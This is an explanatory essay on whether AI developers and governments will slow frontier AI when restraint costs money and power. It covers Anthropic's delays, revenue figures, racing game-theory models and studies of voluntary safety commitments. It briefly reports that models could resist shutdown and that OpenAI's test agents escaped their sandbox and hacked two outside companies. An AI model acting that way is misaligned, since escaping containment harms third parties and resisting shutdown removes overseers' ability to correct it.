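# Will companies and governments hold back AI when it costs them money and power?

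## What does it mean to hold back AI, and what does it cost?

Restraint in AI development means deciding to make an AI model less capable, release it later or offer it less widely than its developer could. It matters most for frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability yet reached. A small group of companies builds these models: OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta and SpaceX's xAI in the United States, and a few Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Many plans for safe AI assume that these companies, or the states that host them, will slow down or stop when a model looks too dangerous. But a frontier model also earns its developer billions of dollars, and governments expect economic and military strength from it, so restraint means giving up some of that money and power.

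By the summer of 2026, people in the AI industry were openly discussing the cost of holding back. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories acknowledged that no company could afford to slow down alone.

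The harms that holding back AI is meant to prevent appear in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026), the company warned that people could use its models to develop weapons and conduct cyberattacks, and that models could act against their users' intent and resist shutdown. It also warned that recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, could produce new models faster than anyone can evaluate them.

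### Where a developer can hold back

A developer can first hold back before pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities from data. A developer that never starts the run saves its cost but gives up the sales, research help and competitive position the model would have brought. Companies do not publish their training schedules, so outsiders cannot see this decision or tell a run abandoned out of caution from one the company could not afford.

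A company that delays a model loses time against its competitors. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Smaller-scale research continued and will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

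Outsiders can only partly confirm that the delay took place. Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. But Anthropic had already told investors in the October prospectus that it was delaying a pretraining run by more than a month, and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. So the company probably did delay something, though no outsider can tell whether November was ever a realistic date.

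Once a model exists, its developer can limit internal deployment, meaning the developer's use of the model for its own work. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes an experimental rule of this kind at Anthropic. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. The rule does not directly reduce sales, but it slows research, and research speed is worth a good deal. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, spent August to October inside Anthropic and concluded that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before, and that the company's own use of AI likely caused around 80% of the speed-up. Staff would notice a breach of the 14-day rule, and an embedded evaluator, an outside expert with employee-like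 access, might too. But Tech Trenches notes that Amodei does not say in his essay that anyone checks.

Limiting who may use a finished model is the form of restraint the public hears about most. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026, and that it likely lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The developer gives up sales to everyone it turns away, but it can still sell to the customers it selects and use the model itself. In August Anthropic disclosed a stronger "Model 2" that it had no plans to release. An analyst told Axios that a company that kept going internally while others slowed would most likely pull ahead of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). Customers who know a model exists can see that the company is refusing them access.

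Withdrawing a released model is the most visible way to hold back AI, and it takes away income that the company already has. Most of Anthropic's customers pay by use, so their payments for a model stop when the company withdraws it. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes the company's warning to investors that it might have to withdraw, retrain or modify deployed models "at significant expense". Withdrawal hardly works for an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, because people keep the copies they already have.

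Outsiders can therefore see more as a model moves from plan to product, but the ability to prevent harm shrinks along the way. They are least able to confirm the decisions that would keep a dangerous capability from existing.

### Alone, together or under the law

Restraint is unilateral when one actor holds back alone, coordinated when several do so under an agreement, and mandated when the law requires it. Amodei's proposals include all three. The 14-day wait is unilateral. In September he asked frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him conceding that some of these would need government support. He also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next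 one. He proposes no general halt and favours pacing, which slows work so that safety can keep up, over pausing, which stops a kind of work for a time.

How much a six-week delay hurts a company depends heavily on whether it waits alone, under an agreement, or under a law. A company that waits alone can lose customers and its lead to rivals. If all companies wait under an agreement, they all earn revenue later, but none falls behind as long as nobody cheats. A law adds penalties for cheating, but it applies only to developers within its jurisdiction.

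One reason a company might hold back too little is that it gets the benefits of its decisions while other people bear some of the harm, which economists call an externality. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, which had no say in OpenAI's decision to run the test. An accident can also hurt competitors. Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident with any company's frontier model could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

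In a collective action problem, everyone would gain if everyone cooperated, but each has a reason not to. For example, when the front rows stand up at a concert, the people behind them stand too, until everyone is standing. Nobody sees better than before, but anyone who sits down alone loses their view. AI developers say they are in this position, and the next section uses formal models of racing to examine whether they are right.

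The distinction matters for choosing remedies because either problem can arise without the other. A single AI company with no rivals would still have reason to take too much risk, since others would bear much of the harm. A group of companies that cared deeply about the public could still race if each believed the others would not stop.

### How much money is at stake

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). In the first half of 2026 it was $16.3 billion. Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) explains that the company reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months, but that $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge that arose because the company's financing notes had gained value. The operating loss was $693 million.

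OpenAI is still private, and its figures come mostly from investor presentations and unnamed people who spoke to reporters. The table draws on The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) and, for Anthropic, the commentator thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so the first row is only a rough comparison.

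| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion | about $10 billion | thezvi; The Straits Times |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $567 million | $10.9 billion | PYMNTS |
| Computing commitments | about $450 billion over seven to ten years (cloud agreements) | about $750 billion by the end of the decade | thezvi; Hindustan Times |
| Funds on hand | about $132 billion (June) | more than $130 billion (September) | thezvi; Hindustan Times |

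News reports often give a larger number, the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. It is unaudited, and each company calculates it differently. OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, which gave a run rate of $50 billion at the end of November. That was down from an earlier figure of about $70 billion, partly because of different accounting treatment, according to Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*.

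Delaying a new model slows revenue growth, though existing models continue to sell. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors new models drive its customers' usage, and with it revenue. Suppose that revenue keeps growing by 45% a quarter, its rate in the third quarter, and that all of this growth depends on new models. Six weeks is 6/13 of a quarter, so a six-week delay divides later revenue by 1.45^(6/13), or about 1.19. A quarter that would have brought in $24.4 billion then brings in about $20.5 billion. The real loss from Anthropic's delay is probably smaller than this difference of about $4 billion, since existing models also win new customers. It could be larger if customers left for a rival and stayed there.

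OpenAI's GPT-6.2 model had a weak debut, and the company's annualized revenue barely changed in the two months after September. It ended nearly 20%, or about $12 billion, below the company's internal outlook. OpenAI wasn't holding anything back, but a company that withholds its best model and sells a weaker one should expect a roughly similar shortfall.

Costs continue during a delay. Most of Anthropic's cloud agreements are noncancelable, and it expects to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026 under one set of contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The chips can still serve customers or run safety research. But revenue depends on use while much of the infrastructure cost is fixed, and Anthropic warned that slower growth could strain its finances, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1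 Confronts Doomsday* reports. With over $130 billion available, neither company would go bankrupt from a six-week delay, and their greater fear is falling behind.

Holding back AI could also hurt people and companies other than the developers financially. OpenAI is a major customer of Oracle, Nvidia and other suppliers, and Axios calls the AI buildout the most expensive infrastructure bet in history. In July 2026, Axios reported that roughly 40% of the US stock market depended on AI and that a record one-third of American wealth was tied to those shares. According to The New Republic, AI stocks also produced nearly three quarters of the S&P 500's gains in 2026. "AI stock" is a loose category, and a short delay at one company would not put all of that value at risk, but a general slowdown might threaten much of it. That gives pension savers and politicians, as well as founders, a reason to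 dislike the idea.

### What states stand to gain

Governments have their own reasons to want fast progress in AI. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, a February 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Amodei compared very powerful AI to a country of ten million people, each with Nobel-level ability in any field. He expected it to speed up economic growth and science, and to be useful for analyzing intelligence and controlling drone swarms. Economic growth also brings in more tax from company profits, salaries and shareholders' gains.

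Military and intelligence advantage is harder to give up than revenue because it is relative. A country that grows more slowly than it could still gets richer, but it becomes less safe if its rival's weapons improve faster than its own. American policymakers fear that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone. Amodei shares this fear, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down while insisting that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

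### When safety pays for itself

Some safety work costs a company nothing in the end. Amodei told *Fortune* that businesses want models that are easily controlled and understood, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). A company that cared only about profit would do much of this work, just as a carmaker fits good brakes, so doing it doesn't show whether a company would give up profit for safety. Amodei thinks the overlap between safety and profit is wide. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

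Anthropic was more guarded with investors. It said it believed the market would reward safe systems, but that the returns on its safety spending were unclear. It also said that safety competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited funds, and warned in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Wang and Soni report that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work.

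The hard case is restraint that still leaves a company worse off after it has counted every such benefit. Real decisions seldom fit that description exactly. Anthropic delayed its training run partly to protect the new model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Stolen weights could endanger the public, but they would also give a competitor the company's most valuable asset, so a selfish firm would have done some of the same work. The 14-day wait is a clearer test because it improves no product, though two weeks is also a small sacrifice.

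## Why might every developer race when all would be safer going slower?

The AI company employees who petitioned for a slowdown in 2026 said that no company could risk slowing down alone. Economists test claims like this with game theory, working out what each party would do if it always chose its best reply to the others. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield applied this approach to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). According to *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), Askell and her colleagues identified legal and economic incentives for AI companies to cut corners on costly safety standards, compared AI with several other industries, and expected that existing competition law would not fix the problem by itself.

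Whether companies are trapped depends on how much each stands to gain or lose, so a numerical example helps.

### Two companies, two choices

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a race between two companies that lasts nine rounds on average. In each round, a company works either safely, moving forward one step, or unsafely, moving forward 1.5 steps. The company further ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, which the two split if they tie. Companies also earn income each round, and they earn more when they work unsafely. But a company that wins or ties after working unsafely may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of this is p if it worked unsafely in every round.

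Suppose each company picks one way of working and sticks to it. Two safe companies tie, so each gets half the prize plus 1 a round for nine rounds, for a total of 59. Two unsafe companies also tie but earn 2 a round, for a total of 68, which each keeps only with probability 1 − p. A lone unsafe company takes the whole prize and earns 2.4 a round, for an average of 121.6(1 − p). Its safe rival gets no prize and earns 0.6 a round, for a total of 5.4.

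| Payoff to a company that | if its rival works safely | if its rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| works safely | 59 | 5.4 |
| works unsafely | 121.6(1 − p) | 68(1 − p) |

Both companies do better if both are safe than if both race when 59 is more than 68(1 − p), so p must be above about 0.132. If its rival is safe, a company does better by staying safe when 59 is more than 121.6(1 − p), so p must be above 0.515. If its rival is unsafe, a company does better by staying safe only when 5.4 is more than 68(1 − p), so p must be above 0.921.

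When p is below 0.132, both companies race and neither regrets it.

When p is between 0.132 and 0.515, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. At p = 0.3, a company with a safe rival gets 85.1 from racing and 59 from being safe. If its rival is unsafe, it gets 47.6 from racing and 5.4 from being safe. So each company races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 47.6 when they could have had 59 by both being safe. Promising each other to be safe doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

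When p is between 0.515 and 0.921, the companies are in a coordination game. At p = 0.6, a company with a safe rival gets 59 by staying safe and 48.6 by racing, while a company with an unsafe rival gets 5.4 by staying safe and 27.2 by racing. Mutual safety and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither company can gain by changing course alone, and which one they reach depends on how much they trust each other. With these payoffs, a company at p = 0.6 should work safely only if it thinks its rival is at least 68% likely to do the same. At p = 0.9, that threshold falls to 3%.

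Above 0.921, working safely is the better choice whatever the rival does.

So across nearly the whole range, the petitioners are right that a company whose rival races does worse by going slowly than by racing too. But the remedy depends on the game, because companies in a coordination game need a good reason to believe each other, while those in a prisoner's dilemma need something to change the payoffs, such as a penalty for racing.

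In Fernández Domingos and Han's model, companies can change their minds each round, which makes safety harder to sustain. In a nine-round race against a rival that always works safely, a company could work unsafely once, win by half a step, and run only a ninth of the full risk. Because winning this way adds so little risk, always working safely is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels they studied (0.1, 0.6 and 0.9). Only unsafe play is stable at 0.1 and 0.6, while at 0.9 the stable strategy is to start safe and then copy the rival's last move. This strategy does well partly because of an odd rule in the model that only a company that wins or ties can suffer the setback, so one that stays half a step behind an unsafe rival is in no danger.

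### When the harm falls on others

In this example a setback hurts only the company that caused it, whereas OpenAI's escaped agents harmed other companies.

If setbacks also harm outsiders, the companies' payoffs and behaviour stay the same, but racing may do more harm than good. At p = 0.1, each racing company has a 10% chance of a setback, and the two together expect 122.4, against 118 if both work safely, a gain of 4.4. That gain is outweighed if each setback harms outsiders by more than 22, which is less than a quarter of the prize. The companies would still race, and they wouldn't want an agreement to stop, because neither loses by racing.

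Harm to the rival does change behaviour. Suppose that whenever the winner has worked unsafely, a single disaster wipes out both companies with probability p. A safe company with an unsafe rival then expects 5.4(1 − p), but would expect 68(1 − p) if it raced too. Racing is therefore the better reply to a racing rival at every p below 1. Staying safe is still the better reply to a safe rival when p is above 0.515, so above that point the companies face a coordination game, in which each does best by matching the other. Because the disaster is shared, no range of p remains in which fear alone would make a company stop racing.

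### What people did when they played

Fernández Domingos and Han also ran the race as an experiment. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them anonymously. Each person played a company and could see both companies' past choices, earnings, risk and progress. The prize was worth £2. The researchers first tested p at 0.6 and 0.9, and later added a group at 0.1.

After the first round, players worked unsafely 64% of the time when p was 0.1, and 56% of the time at both 0.6 and 0.9. The researchers had predicted, in a plan registered beforehand, that players would be safer at 0.9 than at 0.6. They had also predicted that willingness to gamble in a separate task would be linked to unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction.

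These players responded to risk far less than the calculation above suggests. When the risk was 0.9, they made unsafe choices more than half the time, even though a company with almost no trust in its rival should still prefer safety at that level. They also worked safely about a third of the time when the risk was 0.1, where racing is better whatever the rival does.

In analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, the odds that a player would work unsafely were about twice as high if their rival had just done so. That fits the idea that racing spreads by imitation. But when the analysis gives each pair of players its own baseline, the effect is smaller and just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs in which both players were aggressive.

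The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just worked safely, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to working unsafely, but this result is statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. Among players who had just worked unsafely, those further behind were, if anything, slightly less likely to do so again.

Every player had a rival, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the unsafe work was due to competition. The players also had no shareholders, regulator or reputation to think about. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking, but I would not use the percentages to predict what a company will do.

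In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same race in groups of two to five. The models behaved very differently from one another, and adding competitors had no consistent effect. Models could recall the rules well but still lose track of the state of the race, so their choices may not have been strategic.

### How a lead buys safety

Real developers can choose how much care to take, not just whether to be safe or unsafe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models this choice. In the model, as Bova and colleagues set it out, each team has a capability c and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. A disaster then follows with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level, and leaves everyone with nothing. Without a disaster, the winner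 gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to a rival. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. It stays behind as long as

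s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. Bova and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The runner-up then expects 0.2 from overtaking and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 from staying behind, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5 instead, the runner-up would expect 0.3 from overtaking and 0.25 from staying behind, so it would overtake. At this level of enmity, the leader can be completely safe without being overtaken only if its lead is 0.5 or more.

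Extra teams raise the risk because they make close races more likely. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum μ, the average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1). With μ and e both at 0.5, the average risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The risk is lower when teams' capabilities differ widely compared with how much safety slows a team down. With μ at 2, it is 23% for two teams and 45% for five.

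More information can raise the risk too. Suppose two teams choose their safety levels without knowing their own capability or their rival's, and both settle on s. If one team adds a small amount of safety δ, it gains δ in the half of all races that it wins. But it also loses an extra fraction δ/μ of races to its rival, and each of those losses reduces its payoff by es. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(2e), which is 0.5 when μ and e are equal. The risk of disaster is then 50%, compared with 67% when both teams know both capabilities. A team that knows how far behind it is can work out exactly how much safety it must cut to win, while a team without that information might cut safety for nothing.

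### When racing and pacing are both stable

Teams in that model choose once and can't respond to each other, whereas real developers watch their rivals for years. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) therefore examines when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without any government telling them to.

The model's two companies can advance at any speed from zero to one and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than one. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced company is beyond what safety research can handle, and it can then happen at any moment. It would permanently end both companies' profits. Until a disaster happens, each company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Racing means going at full speed, and pacing means advancing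 no faster than safety research.

Racing makes a company's capability grow faster by 1 − g. If both companies race, each one's profit grows faster by (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's progress cancels part of the gain. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more profit growth, (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the "effective hazard", a number that summarizes the disaster risk from racing.

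- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it lies between the two amounts, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

In one worked case, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. From a level start, each company gets about 0.345 if both race and 0.40 if both pace, which is about 16% more. But a leader that slows down against a rival that always races gets 0.340, about 1.5% less than if it had raced too. Both companies would prefer that they both pace, yet they still race if each expects the other to.

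Faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patience all favour pacing. With faster safety research, a company that keeps pace with it gives up less growth. But a race is still possible when safety research moves almost as fast as racing companies do.

One way to sustain a slowdown is for both companies to pace until one breaks away, after which both race permanently. This threat works only if they notice a breakaway in time. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where a company's newest models stay hidden for a while before release, as Anthropic's "Model 2" did. If racing is twice as fast as pacing and models stay hidden for six months, a company that breaks away gains three months' worth of full-speed progress before its rival can react. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing then lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten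 it.

This differs from the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that information raises the risk, because teams there can use information only to decide how much safety to cut. In the repeated version, they can also use it to respond to a rival's move. AI developers release model after model, so I think the repeated version is closer to their situation. That would change if one company came close to building a model that would settle the race.

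Two features of the model may make restraint look easier than it is. First, companies in the model hold back because a disaster would permanently end their profits, so the prospect of an accident that hurt the public but left both companies in business would not restrain them. Second, when one company is ahead, pacing requires it to wait while its rival catches up at full speed, and a company with a lead of only months may be unwilling to do that. On the other hand, Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if companies also cared about the damage to society.

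### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. He looks at two rivals close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any intellectual task that people can. Whoever deploys it first pays a cost I. With probability π the system works as intended and is worth V, of which the follower gets a share S. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each rival D. Their expected payoffs are

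Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so its size doesn't affect the decision of a company that compares only leading and following. Leading is better than following once V exceeds I/[(1 − 2S)π], but it has a positive expected payoff only once V exceeds [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the gap between these two values the suicide region, because companies inside it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

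Suppose I is 10, D is 100, π is one half, and the follower wins nothing. Leading is better than following once V passes 20, but its expected value is positive only above 120. At V = 100, the leader expects to lose 10 and the follower expects to lose 50, so each would rather lead. If D doubles to 200, the upper limit rises to 220 and the lower one stays at 20. In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe therefore widens the suicide region without deterring anyone from leading.

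Tan's algebra is right, but the conclusion assumes that the rival will deploy anyway. If the rival would also wait, then at V = 100 a company loses 10 by deploying and nothing by waiting, so it should wait. The suicide region is therefore a coordination game again, in which mutual waiting is stable as long as each side trusts the other to wait.

Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their model describes the time before a race begins, and that once a race is under way, rivals accelerate by default. That may describe 2026 fairly, but it is a claim about what companies believe, and the result would change if those beliefs changed.

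Developers are right that slowing down alone usually leaves them worse off, but it is much less clear whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma. The more a disaster would harm the companies themselves, the more their position resembles a coordination game, in which they would keep to a slowdown if they trusted each other to do the same. If the harm would fall mostly on other people, trust between companies would do very little to stop the race.

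### How well do the assumptions hold?

None of these models uses data on what AI companies actually do. Their value depends on whether a few shared assumptions are true.

The most important assumption is that the winner takes all or nearly all. If the runner-up in the first example received 40 of the 100, a lone unsafe company would expect 81.6(1 − p) and its safe rival 45.4. Working safely would then be the better choice, whatever the rival did, once p passed 0.33 instead of 0.92. Bova and colleagues find something similar for a "windfall clause", a promise by AI companies to donate a large share of any enormous profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half the prize, and the teams regard those donations as only 20% as bad as a disaster, the leader in the earlier example raises its safety from 0.4 to 0.72. In Tan's model, the follower needs a larger share, about 45% of the prize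 with the numbers above, to close the suicide region.

Anthropic and OpenAI each take in billions of dollars a quarter, and Google and others compete with them, so today's market is not winner-takes-all. That assumption is about the future. Tan expects the first AGI to give its owner military and economic dominance, which nobody can check in advance. A company that believes this prediction will act as if the winner takes all, even if the prediction turns out to be false.

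Whether developers race also depends on how far off the prize is. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models an earlier version of the race above, in which developers copy whichever strategy earns the most. When the prize was close and unsafe work was 1.5 times as fast, developers raced against their common interest if the risk of a setback was between 0.33 and 0.78. When the prize was so remote that income along the way mattered more, safe developers did better unless the risk of a setback and the chance of getting caught were both low. Talk of AGI within a few years could therefore make companies less careful even if nothing else changes.

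The models also treat safety as something that slows a developer down. That is only partly true, since some safety work benefits the developer enough to make up for the delay, and some people expect competition to spread good safety practices in a "race to the top". In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader with a lead of 0.2 would choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4 if each unit of safety slowed developers half as much. Safety methods that slow developers less would therefore reduce the pressure to race even if no company became more public-spirited. But Anthropic's 14-day wait is pure delay, and the models describe that kind of safety well.

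In most of the models, both sides have the same abilities and the same view of the danger. In reality some companies are behind, and they have the least reason to hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the follower always races until it catches up. Companies also tend to trust themselves more than their rivals. Tan shows that this makes things worse, because a company that thinks it is safer than its rival sees going first as a way to protect everyone. Both companies may think this, even though at least one of them must be wrong. In the example with V and D, a company that puts its own chance of success at 50% and its rival's at 40% would be willing to deploy first even if the technology were worth nothing.

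Finally, AI developers don't know the risk, unlike the players in these examples, and one developer that thinks the danger is small can be enough to start a race. Suppose that one company in the first example thinks p is 0.1 and the other thinks it is 0.6. The optimistic company races whatever the other does. If the worried company realises this, it expects 27.2 from racing and 5.4 from working safely, so it races too, although it would have kept to a slowdown with an equally worried rival.

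A serious accident might bring their estimates closer together. Tan expects that even a disaster short of extinction would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard favours pacing. In the first example, an accident that raised the optimist's estimate from 0.1 to 0.6 would make a slowdown possible, but each company would still have to believe that the other had changed its mind.

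## Have AI companies kept their voluntary safety promises?

A company that would lose by slowing down alone can still promise to slow down if others do. In a coordination game, that promise may be enough if rivals believe it. Since 2023, AI companies have made voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law compels them to keep. Their record shows how reliable such promises are when keeping them means giving something up, and how much reason the companies have to trust each other.

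### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangerous abilities by attacking them (red-teaming), share information about risks, guard unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who find flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, report on what their models can and cannot do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

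Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the 16 companies had done. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taken word for word from the text, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

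The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with four indicators, or 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did best where keeping the promise took the least sacrifice. All 16 reported what their models can do, which is also how they sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority. The average score for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34%, and half the companies scored zero. Marking AI-generated sound and images had the best average, 92%, but this was inflated because companies that made no models for generating sound or images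 passed automatically. The eight that did averaged 84%.

Security of model weights had the worst average, 17%. It covered three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three, no company met all of them, and eleven companies met none. (One passage of the paper gives the average as 22.9%, but the company scores fit the lower figure.)

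A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the others without saying so. It may have had good reason to keep quiet about weight security, since a detailed description of its defences would help a thief. Some of the companies that scored zero also hardly develop models of their own and have little to guard. But Anthropic disclosed that it had an insider-risk programme, and OpenAI and Microsoft described their access controls, so other companies could probably have revealed something similar without much danger.

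An earlier check suggests that a lack of public disclosure doesn't fully explain the gaps. Wang and colleagues report that in 2024 the journalist Heikkilä, writing for MIT Technology Review, directly asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. They pointed to red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but she found less evidence of progress on sharing information and on reporting by outsiders. The later study also found gaps in these two areas, among others.

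A score of 1 can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even when the same company did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because of its partnership with Thorn, a child-safety organisation, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

It is also hard to tell how much of this work the promises caused. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had at least 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the commitments better.

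The scores are limited evidence of restraint, though, because none of the 30 indicators covers whether a company delayed or withheld a model that did badly in testing. A company could have met all 30, found that its model helped people make weapons, reported the finding and released the model anyway.

### Promising to stop at Seoul

In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, sixteen developers voluntarily agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below them. Each also agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, by the next summit in February 2025.

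*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve companies that had published frameworks by then. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine leading developers up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta and xAI had published frameworks and updated them. The Chinese developers Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had published none, and the institute urged the French company Mistral to publish a full one. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments, so they broke no promise there. Z.ai (then called Zhipu) and Mistral did sign. Z.ai had therefore missed the deadline by about 16 months, and Mistral had at best partly met it.

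Publishing a framework is easier than keeping the rest of the Seoul promise, which is to write down in advance the conditions under which the company would stop. Stelling and colleagues, who work at or with the nonprofit SaferAI, scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. By their standard, a company should state the greatest risk it will accept, choose measurable signs that a model is approaching that level, and decide which safeguards must then be in place. If it can't put those safeguards in place, it should pause.

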